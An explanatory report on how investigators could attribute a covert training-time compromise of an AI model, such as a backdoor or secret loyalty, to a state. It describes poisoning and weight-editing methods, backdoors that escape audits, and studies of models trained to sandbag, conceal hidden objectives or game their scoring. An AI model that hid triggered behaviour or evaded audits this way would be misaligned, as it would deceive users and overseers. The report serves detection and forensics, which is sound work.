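# Attributing a Covert Training-Time Compromise of an AI Model to a State

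## What a training-time compromise is and what it means to attribute one

A training-time compromise is a covert change that someone makes to an AI model's behaviour before its release, through its training data, training process or weights (the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output). The altered model may behave normally until its input contains a particular signal, or it may favour an outside party's interests across many tasks. Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who is responsible for an act. Investigators have attributed computer intrusions since the 1980s, and when the culprit appears to be another state, the judgement can lead to indictments, sanctions or retaliation. Applying this practice to a compromised model first requires understanding how developers make models.

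### The stages of training, and who can reach them

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, they run text through a network and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers can't commission that much writing, so they scrape it from the web, and nobody can read it all.

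Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore attempt data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "spray and pray", because an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. The odds of success may still be better than the name suggests. They cite Anthropic researchers who found that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also cite a lone security researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", whose text in public code repositories ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users get round its safety restrictions.

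Developers next fine-tune the base model on much smaller and more carefully made datasets. They train it first on examples of ideal answers. They then use human comparisons between answers to build a scoring model, whose scores guide a further round of training. Most of this material is private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider or someone who has stolen an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet it less strictly than they vet web text. Outsiders can still influence some of the data, because some developers collect comparisons from large numbers of outside participants and some learn from ordinary users' ratings of answers.

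A person who can access the stored weights needs no data to compromise the model. Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which an attacker replaces the real model with a corrupted one trained elsewhere. They worry less about direct edits to the weights, because crude edits are obvious when compared with checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. But the edits they discuss do blunt damage, such as setting weights to zero. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that changing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits. Banerjee and Aarne's optimism about detection may therefore still be justified, provided someone looks for the edits.

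Then the developer releases the model, either by publishing the weights or by keeping them on its own servers and selling access. Other companies fine-tune it and build products on it, and they inherit any compromise it contains. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviours persisted through a downstream user's fine-tuning and through additional safety training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to compromise coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), with malicious code running on the victim's machine as one possible result. The organisation that notices the harm may be several companies removed from where the compromise was introduced, so an investigator needs the model lineage, the record of which earlier models and datasets a model was built from.

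Knowing which stage was compromised narrows the list of suspects, but some stages narrow it more than others. Almost anyone could have poisoned a web page, whereas an altered fine-tuning set points to staff, contractors and anyone who had their passwords. Neither finding shows whether a state was responsible, because an intelligence service can publish a web page as easily as a hobbyist can, and it can also recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely attackers, citing their resources and their record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial systems. That is a reason to consider states as suspects in any given case, but it isn't evidence that one of them was responsible.

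### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a random string, or something broader, like the kind of project the model is working on. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its developer intended, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

The definition of a backdoor does not specify whose purposes it serves. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately instilled, to advance a particular party's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that party the "principal" and gives as examples a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. A plainer word is "beneficiary". The definition excludes a model that favours its maker under a published policy, because that loyalty is disclosed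 and the public can argue about it. It also excludes a model that picks up a bias from its training data without anyone intending it.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects behaviour. At the narrow end, only a single password triggers it, while at the wide end the model treats every interaction as a possible chance to help the beneficiary. Action breadth is the range of actions the loyalty can produce, from one specific output fixed in advance by whoever trained the model to whatever the model judges would serve the beneficiary in the circumstances.

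Suppose someone has altered a coding model so that it writes sound code for most customers but introduces subtle security flaws when the surrounding files show signs of US government work. Its activation is fairly narrow, because the flaws depend on a recognisable kind of project. Its action is narrower than it looks, because the exact flaw varies with the program but the kind of harm stays the same. The model has a backdoor, and if the flaws were meant to let a foreign intelligence service into government systems, it also has a secret loyalty. The two categories only partly overlap, since a prankster's backdoor may benefit nobody in particular and a broad loyalty may have no trigger that anyone could isolate.

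How feasible this is depends on the kind of loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf without any trigger. They judged that the models they knew lacked the necessary awareness and agency, but expected that to change soon. This is compatible with Kwon and colleagues' point that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that these evade black-box audits, which only put questions to the model and read its answers. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* reproduces Kwon and colleagues' chart of the two dimensions. Existing research covers only part of the chart, and the essay's author worries most about its broad edges. An investigator facing a broad loyalty would have few worked examples to compare it with.

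Kwon and colleagues think it helps defenders that a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, since this gives them something definite to test for. For attribution, the beneficiary can be misleading. A loyalty to some government identifies who would benefit, but someone with the skill to instil that loyalty could do it precisely so that the government would take the blame. Evidence planted for this purpose is a false flag. Investigators therefore have to distinguish the beneficiary, at least at the outset, from the operator (the person or group that carried out the compromise) and from the sponsor (the government that ordered, directed or controlled the operator).

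### Which machine, which person, which responsible party

These roles also have to be separated in ordinary intrusions. Herbert Lin argues in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that "who is responsible?" can refer to a machine, the person who launched the intrusion, or the party ultimately responsible, and that the answer worth seeking depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Identifying a machine may be enough to block an attack in progress, but punishing a government requires establishing that it was ultimately responsible.

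In Lin's deliberately messy example, someone attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, has taken control of her machine from a keyboard in Greece. The group's head, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who did not mention hacking but complained about some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

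If the logs still exist, investigators can trace the machines through Arkansas to Greece. They need other evidence to show that George was at the keyboard, since anyone could have been using his login. Lin imagines that eight days before the attack, George posted a question about the San Francisco site in a forum that US intelligence had infiltrated. Even then, one could make a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Lin thinks that without an agreed international rule, choosing among them is a policy and political judgement, informed but not settled by the facts.

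The same questions largely apply to a corrupted model. The machine might be the server that hosted the poisoned text, or the workstation from which someone altered a fine-tuning dataset. The human being is the operator. The ultimately responsible party may be a sponsor, or there may be no government behind the operator. An answer to one question may give clues to the next, as Lin says, but it does not settle it. For example, an employee's account can point to an employee, who may have lost the password, taken a bribe, or acted out of spite.

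### What counts as evidence

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues for the research institute RAND, sorts the evidence investigators use into technical, political and all-source indicators.

Technical indicators are the traces an attack leaves in machines, such as text strings inside malicious code, timestamps, passwords, network addresses, and the servers the attacker used to keep control. They can be informative, but a careful attacker can fake all of them. Davis and colleagues describe a Russian-speaking group that worked from a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer and included Arabic strings and Hindi characters in its operation, probably to confuse investigators. Davis and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to spend resources on forging any indicator that investigators come to treat as decisive.

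Political indicators concern motive and context, such as who stood to gain and who had the specialised knowledge that the target required. Observers blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, partly on this reasoning. The same reasoning failed in 2015, when hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Islamic State seemed to have an obvious motive, but within months French authorities and the security firm FireEye had traced the attack to a group with links to the Russian government. A secret loyalty makes it even more tempting to infer the culprit from motive, because the party the model favours seems to be the one that gains.

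All-source intelligence combines intercepted communications, informants' reports, publicly available information and other material. It can reveal intentions, which technical traces rarely do. But few countries have much of it, and those that do are reluctant to disclose it, so a government may have a strong case that outsiders cannot assess.

In practice investigators combine the three. Lin recounts how the security firm Mandiant in 2013 attributed a seven-year espionage campaign to a unit of the Chinese army. Its evidence included network addresses in Shanghai, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, a list of victims that matched the industries China regarded as strategic, and a military unit of the right size, mission and location. Mandiant asserted high confidence but conceded that another secret and well-funded organisation might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.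 Much of the evidence's persuasive force came from years of repeated activity, whereas a compromised model might be the only thing its operator ever made.

### Uncertainty from the technical level to the political

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree, not a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve, and divides the work into levels. At the tactical level, investigators study how the incident happened in technical terms. At the operational level, they study what sort of operation it was and what profile the attacker fits. At the strategic level, they consider who is responsible and why they did it. Investigators need not start at the tactical level. An informant might report that a foreign service has tampered with a model before any test of the model shows anything odd.

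Uncertainty is likely to grow at higher levels of attribution. Forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but determining motive requires competing hypotheses and, in the end, judgement. Rid and Buchanan add that detail at one level does not justify confidence at another. Engineers might write hundreds of pages identifying the weights that carry a backdoor and still be unable to say whether a government paid for it.

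Their scheme assumes fairly reliable evidence at the lowest level, which a trained model often won't provide. An ordinary implant is a program that somebody wrote, and analysts can take it apart. A model's behaviour comes from training and is spread across its weights, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned data may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Most of the technical indicators in the RAND study have no counterpart in the weights, which contain no compile time or author's comments. A model that weakens code wherever customers install it also doesn't have to contact its operator's server. Any traces tend to be in datasets, logs and saved checkpoints.

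In July 2026, China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code, a programming tool from the US company Anthropic, contained a "backdoor" that could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic disputed this. The complaint concerned the tool's software, not anything a model had learned, so the authorities could name the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and tell companies to install a newer, cleaned one, according to All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. If a model had learned the behaviour in training, there might be no specific passage of code for the two sides to argue over.

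Investigators also cannot rely on the presumption of malice that often helps them with intrusions. Lin observes that some system behaviour is so unlikely to be innocent that investigators assume bad intent before they have a suspect. But models often make odd mistakes, including writing insecure code, so a few more bugs of a familiar kind will not look like sabotage.

Delay makes these problems worse. Lin notes that clues may surface only long after the act, and that an internet provider may keep the records linking an address to a customer for only a short time. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical scenario, the developer of a widely used coding agent discovers the compromise nine months after release, and even longer after the poisoning. By then the web page may have changed and the employee may have left.

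An intruder can delete malware and leave, but if someone has kept an exact copy of a model's weights, analysts can rerun the suspicious situation as often as they like. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security firm Check Point replayed 64 times the moment when a Qwen model attempted an upload to a Beijing server. Such repetition helps establish what a model does, but it cannot reveal who wanted the model to behave that way.

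### No public precedent

In English-language reporting as of 6 December 2026, no government appears to have publicly attributed a confirmed training-time backdoor in a widely used model to a state. Official claims in Chinese or Russian are harder to rule out. According to a summary in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World said in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in any major Chinese model, even though US officials were citing backdoors as one reason to restrict those models.

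The nearest thing to a precedent is an accusation of copying models' abilities, which is a different act from corrupting their training. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and the agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of doing this to American models without permission, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies claimed only that the government likely knew, which falls well short of claiming that it ordered, directed or controlled the campaigns.

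There may be no public case because no state has tried, because none that tried has been caught, or because a government knows of a case and has kept quiet. The last explanation has a precedent. Intruders took 21.5 million personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015. Davis and colleagues noted two years later that the US government had still not publicly accused China, which was widely blamed for the breach.

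## Preserving the evidence and confirming the hidden behaviour

The person who first notices a model misbehaving often cannot inspect its internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) presents a general method for investigating AI incidents that is built around this problem. It argues that an investigator's access matters more than the type of AI system, because access determines what the investigator can collect, preserve and conclude. The paper calls the method a first scaffold, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

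### Three levels of access

White-box access means holding the model's weights, checkpoints, training data and training configuration, as the developer normally does. Grey-box access means holding the records of a deployment but not the model itself, as a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually does. An investigator with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

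| Access | What the investigator can collect | What the investigator can do | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, checkpoints, training data, configurations, logs | Compare weights with a known good copy, examine internal activity, look for the training examples responsible | Can support a causal account |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, documents the system consulted, records of its actions | Reconstruct the incident and replay it on the parts within reach | Partial and probabilistic |
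| Black-box | Inputs, outputs, timing, reported version | Question the model, analyse its outputs, build an imitation of it to study | Describes behaviour, with low confidence about the cause |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the differences with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference files does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model's provider can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. An outside regulator can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from the inputs. The regulator therefore cannot confirm a training-time compromise, because a sound model could cause the same harm by obeying a malicious document.

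Investigators often have some kinds of access to a model but not others. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) can examine its internals, but usually can't see the training data. A government that suspected a foreign open-weight model would probably be in this position. It could learn a good deal about what the model does, but much less about how the model came to do it.

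### What to collect first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the evidence that will disappear soonest before they turn to anything durable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from most to least volatile:

1. working memory on the chips that run the model, which may last only for a single request
2. the full text the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents
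3. network traffic and commands in transit
4. the memory of the host computers
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the document stores that the system searches
7. records of an AI agent's actions, and its saved memory
8. checkpoints and weights
9. training data, the training process and the model lineage

They advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, even where more durable evidence would be more informative. They also note that the provider tends to hold the evidence that best explains an incident, so whoever was harmed cannot access it.

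This order needs some adjustment for a training-time compromise. The second and fifth items matter a great deal, because investigators who have no record of the input may never learn what the trigger was. But the compromise happened long before the incident, and the evidence of it is at the bottom of the list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call training data and lineage the most stable layer, which is true in that stored files don't decay by themselves, but people can delete them. A developer may discard old checkpoints to save space, and an insider who hears about the investigation may delete evidence. So while one group saves the inputs and logs, another should get the developer to suspend all routine deletion and copy the training records to storage that its own staff cannot alter.

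### Proving that the evidence has not changed

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two people who compute the same hash can be confident they hold the same file. Investigators should hash weights and datasets as soon as they acquire them, sign the hashes digitally so that others can check who recorded them, and log every transfer. This log is the chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and whether it changed.

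A hash cannot show whether someone changed a file before the hash was computed. Suppose an insider replaced the compromised weights with clean ones in March and investigators hashed the files in June. Even with a flawless chain of custody from then on, the investigators would have preserved the wrong model. The developer therefore needs to hash its files routinely, without waiting for a problem, and store the hashes where the people who handle the weights cannot edit them. This is especially important because the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, may also employ the culprit.

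Preserving the evidence is harder for an investigator who can only use the model through the provider's service, because the provider may update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation without telling anyone. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the regulator has saved transcripts and the version name the service reported, then learns that the model has changed. If the suspicious behaviour no longer occurs, the regulator cannot tell whether the provider removed a backdoor, fixed an ordinary fault, or stopped the behaviour by accident while changing something else.

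Dehghantanha and Homayoun's remedy is "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed output and the exact model, settings and other context that produced it. They say the field still lacks this capability. Even with it, an investigator should not expect to reproduce a transcript word for word, because models usually generate text partly at random and the output also depends on settings and retrieved documents. The investigator should instead try to reproduce how often the behaviour appears over many runs, as in Check Point's replays of the Qwen model.

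### The records a developer must have kept

If the developer kept poor records, no later diligence can replace them. Investigators of a training-time compromise need at least four kinds:

- Checkpoints from throughout training, so that they can find out when the behaviour appeared.
- Snapshots of the data exactly as the model received it at each stage, with sources and dates. A list of web addresses is not enough, because the pages may have changed.
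- Configurations, meaning the code, the settings, the order in which training used the data, and the random numbers that the process started from. Without these, nobody can repeat the training.
- Access logs that show who read, altered or approved each dataset, checkpoint and configuration.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's inventory of evidence covers the first three fairly well, but it mostly describes the system. An investigator who hopes to name an operator also needs records of people. They recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components, and mention fingerprinting methods that can help establish whether one model derives from another. Both would help trace an inherited compromise.

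The law may eventually require some of these records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and their providers to keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even once the duties apply, event logs mainly record how a system behaved in use. They could help to date an incident, but they wouldn't show who had edited a fine-tuning dataset a year earlier.

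### Showing that the behaviour exists

In the case of the coding model that might be introducing security flaws into US government software, the investigators have its exact weights and a few alarming programs. To confirm the behaviour, they would write new programming tasks and give the model several versions of each, changing only the surrounding files. In one version, the files show signs of US government work. In the others, they suggest a different government or a private bank. Reviewers would then look for flaws in the resulting programs without knowing which version produced each one. The investigators should also run the tasks on a related, uncompromised model, such as an early checkpoint, to check whether government software is simply harder to write safely.

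Investigators need to test many programs because models write some insecure code even without a trigger. If 10% of ordinary programs contain a flaw and the suspected trigger raises that to 20%, a standard calculation shows that they need about 200 programs in each condition for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Investigators who test 100 harmless phrases at a 5% significance threshold should expect about five to look like triggers by chance. A candidate therefore deserves attention only if it works again on new tasks that weren't used to select it.

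Matched controls can also prevent a false discovery inside the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US research programme called TrojAI, describes a search for the internal features that represent a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The researchers compared the compromised model with a clean one, and also tested "talkative", a harmless word that was about as common. In several layers, texts with and without the trigger had less in common in the compromised model than in the clean one. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared entirely harmless texts, so they could not conclude that they had found the backdoor.

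An internal feature may reliably indicate that a trigger is present but contribute little to the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch to another language. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing them rarely stopped the switch, while suppressing certain other features did. Before telling a court that a component produces the behaviour, an engineer therefore has to change that component and check whether the behaviour changes too.

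Next, a second team should repeat the test with its own tasks and its own copy of the hashed weights, working only from a written description of the suspected behaviour. It should receive several models, some of them clean, without knowing which is the suspect. Experiments with human auditors suggest that this caution is justified.

### How auditors perform when someone knows the answer

In an auditing game, one team prepares models and another tries to find out what the first team did. Samuel Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. This is encouraging evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective when one exists, but we can learn little from it about how often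 the same people would mistakenly report one in a model that has none.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners also tested this, in a game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The other three were harmless, but their builders were allowed to give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A group of three or four auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They identified one of the underperforming models but missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

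The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored an underperforming model's full ability, which helped them find the one they had missed. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the final score was still only two out of five. The wider access probably helped, but the auditors had also already spent weeks of working time studying the same models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team of auditors and ten models, counting an easier practice game, are too few to estimate error rates.

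Sheshadri and colleagues tested on a larger scale by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to admit to them. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified a model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. For the group of models hardest to audit, its average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

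These figures are generous in one respect, because the agent could submit ten guesses and was counted as successful if any one was right. A list of ten guesses would not be enough evidence to accuse a government. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might do better.

In this experiment, the best black-box tools outperformed tools that read the model's internal activity. More access may still allow firmer conclusions, because the agent only had to guess what the behaviour was. Clever questioning may be the quickest way to form a suspicion, but investigators need the weights and the training records to show what caused the behaviour. The successful black-box tools also required control over the exact text that the model continues, which a commercial service may not offer to an outsider. Black-box audits have also missed narrow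 secret loyalties.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Investigators sometimes have a model's weights without knowing what its trigger might be. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft for this situation. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor, so the scanner tries to make the model reproduce them. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The resulting text often contains fragments of the poisoned data, including the trigger.

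The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and tests whether each one affects the model as a trigger would. It measures whether the model processes the phrase almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes less varied, and whether the output departs from what the model would otherwise have written. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

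The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is good but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and mainly backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase. They offer no formal guarantee. Microsoft says in its summary that the scanner does not work on models available only through an online service, and that it should be one defence among several. The scanner can find candidate phrases without advance knowledge of the backdoor, but to confirm the insecure-code backdoors, the researchers had to decide to look for security flaws, which they counted with a program. A model that slanted its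 policy advice in favour of a foreign government would need a different measure, and probably a more disputable one.

The scanner's central assumption may also fail for subtler triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which responded to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

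Their alternative is to train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then give the suspect and the imitation thousands of varied prompts and look for the ones where they differ most. In one test, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered the backdoor, and the method ranked related prompts far higher than chance would have. Prompts that merely resemble the trigger also stand out, which suggests to investigators where to look. However, the researchers also used the method to look for political censorship in Chinese models and for models that had learned to cheat on coding tests, so investigators who find a large difference still have to work out what kind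 of unusual behaviour it marks.

### The TrojAI programme

The longest public effort to detect backdoors is TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. Competing teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The two best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful.

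The detectors tended to learn quirks of the models they were tuned on. In one round with large language models, the best detectors from four teams separated compromised models from clean ones perfectly. When the evaluators tried those detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, some did much worse, and the worst did little better than guessing. An earlier round with smaller models showed only a slight decline. This weakness matters because an intelligence service might be content with a backdoor that works only some of the time, especially in a model with millions of users.

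Reese and colleagues found that clean models can contain "natural" trojans, unintended weaknesses that resemble planted backdoors, so a detector's alarm does not prove tampering. They also conclude that no one yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely. A developer who discovers one should therefore preserve an untouched copy of the model before attempting any repair, since the repair may damage the evidence without fully removing the backdoor.

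Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas that the TrojAI programme covered only partly or not at all. The most widely used models are much larger. Reese and colleagues also say that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. That seems too strong given the results of the newer scanners, but no published error rate from TrojAI applies directly to a leading model of 2026.

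### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect too much of detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that performs well, but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the model's decision by altering an application very slightly. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

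They prove two main results, which cover different situations.

The black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which most of modern cryptography depends. Under that assumption, someone can add a backdoor such that an auditor who can only query the model has no efficient way to find a single input on which it differs from the original. The backdoor activates when the input contains a hidden, valid digital signature, which is as hard to forge as one on a bank transfer. Seeing working triggers does not help anyone make new ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature-checking machinery from a white-box inspection, in which the auditor can read the weights, and do not claim that it would escape one.

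Under the white-box result, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and all the training data. This result is much stronger but also much narrower, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose features come from random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes that a certain kind of hidden pattern in random data is hard to find. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

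Large language models are different, because their training starts from random weights and then adjusts them extensively. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this second kind would survive that adjustment. Their broader statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" under standard assumptions is easy to read too broadly. They have shown that no general-purpose test can catch every backdoor in every kind of model, but not that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists in any large language model or that the backdoors people actually plant are of this kind.

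The theorem also concerns only what an auditor can learn by examining the model and its data, not evidence from emails, access logs or witnesses. The white-box version works entirely through the random numbers, so a record of where those numbers came from could expose what an examination of the weights would miss. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them jointly.

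Backdoors that come from data poisoning may be easier to analyse. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model learns the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels on poisoned examples, that rule cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection. The attacker relies on training to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with the same number of examples can run the same process and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this result.

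The defender needs the weights, though, and a representative set of inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor. Those inputs would have to come from red-teaming or records of earlier incidents, which is another reason to save logs early. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing the rule from such examples, but does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor in the first place. It also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights or introduced through the random numbers.

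### What a clean audit and a confirmed trigger are worth

The weight of a clean audit depends on how likely the test was to detect the kind of compromise in question. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a model contains a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors, as it did for fixed sentences, and never raises a false alarm, the probability of a backdoor falls to about 11%. If it catches only 20%, because the trigger depends on subtle differences in meaning, the probability falls to about 44%. No one knows the detection rate for backdoors made by a competent intelligence service, since every published rate comes from backdoors that researchers made themselves. Auditors should therefore report exactly which behaviours, triggers and model versions they tested, and should not certify that a model is clean.

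A confirmed trigger is much stronger evidence about the model, but it still does not identify an operator, let alone a sponsor, and its wording can mislead. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial or altered versions of a trigger often work, and in one case their scanner recovered a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. That phrase was a by-product of the search, so an analyst could not have used it to infer the language of the real trigger's author. Even if a recovered phrase is the original, the operator may have chosen it as a false flag.

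A backdoor triggered by digital signatures would be a partial exception, because only someone with the secret key could produce new triggers. Finding that key on a suspect's computer would link the suspect to the backdoor more firmly than anything in the weights could. Investigators would still have to show that the suspect had not stolen the key and that nobody had planted it.

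## Telling a deliberate implant from an accident of training

Investigators who have confirmed a hidden behaviour still have to show that somebody intended it. If nobody did, there is no operator to look for, and the behaviour is not a secret loyalty, which is deliberate by definition.

To count as a deliberate implant, the particular harm must also have been intended. A developer may deliberately train a model to refuse questions about Tibetan independence without knowing that the same training makes it write worse code for Tibetans. The bad code would then be an accident, even though the refusals were policy and both suit the same government.

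### How a model can acquire a bias nobody planned

The simplest explanation for a Chinese model's political slant is its training text. Chinese law requires generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and much of the Chinese text available for training comes from a censored web. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found that Chinese models' alignment with the Communist Party deepens with each new model, and Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. Some of this slant is deliberate, but the law behind it is public.

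A slant on one subject can spread to others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers that were factually defensible and mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation. The model then moved to the right on criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. The researchers chose these slants themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens by chance. But a developer who used this training only to change the model's answers on economics would have unintentionally changed its answers on the other subjects too.

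In 2025, Jan Betley and several colleagues discovered that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave elsewhere, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In the standard example, recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a well-behaved model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code starts to praise dictators and suggest crimes in unrelated conversations. Most of this wider misbehaviour disappears if the training prompts present the same code as material for a security course. Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so far, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misbehaviour shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

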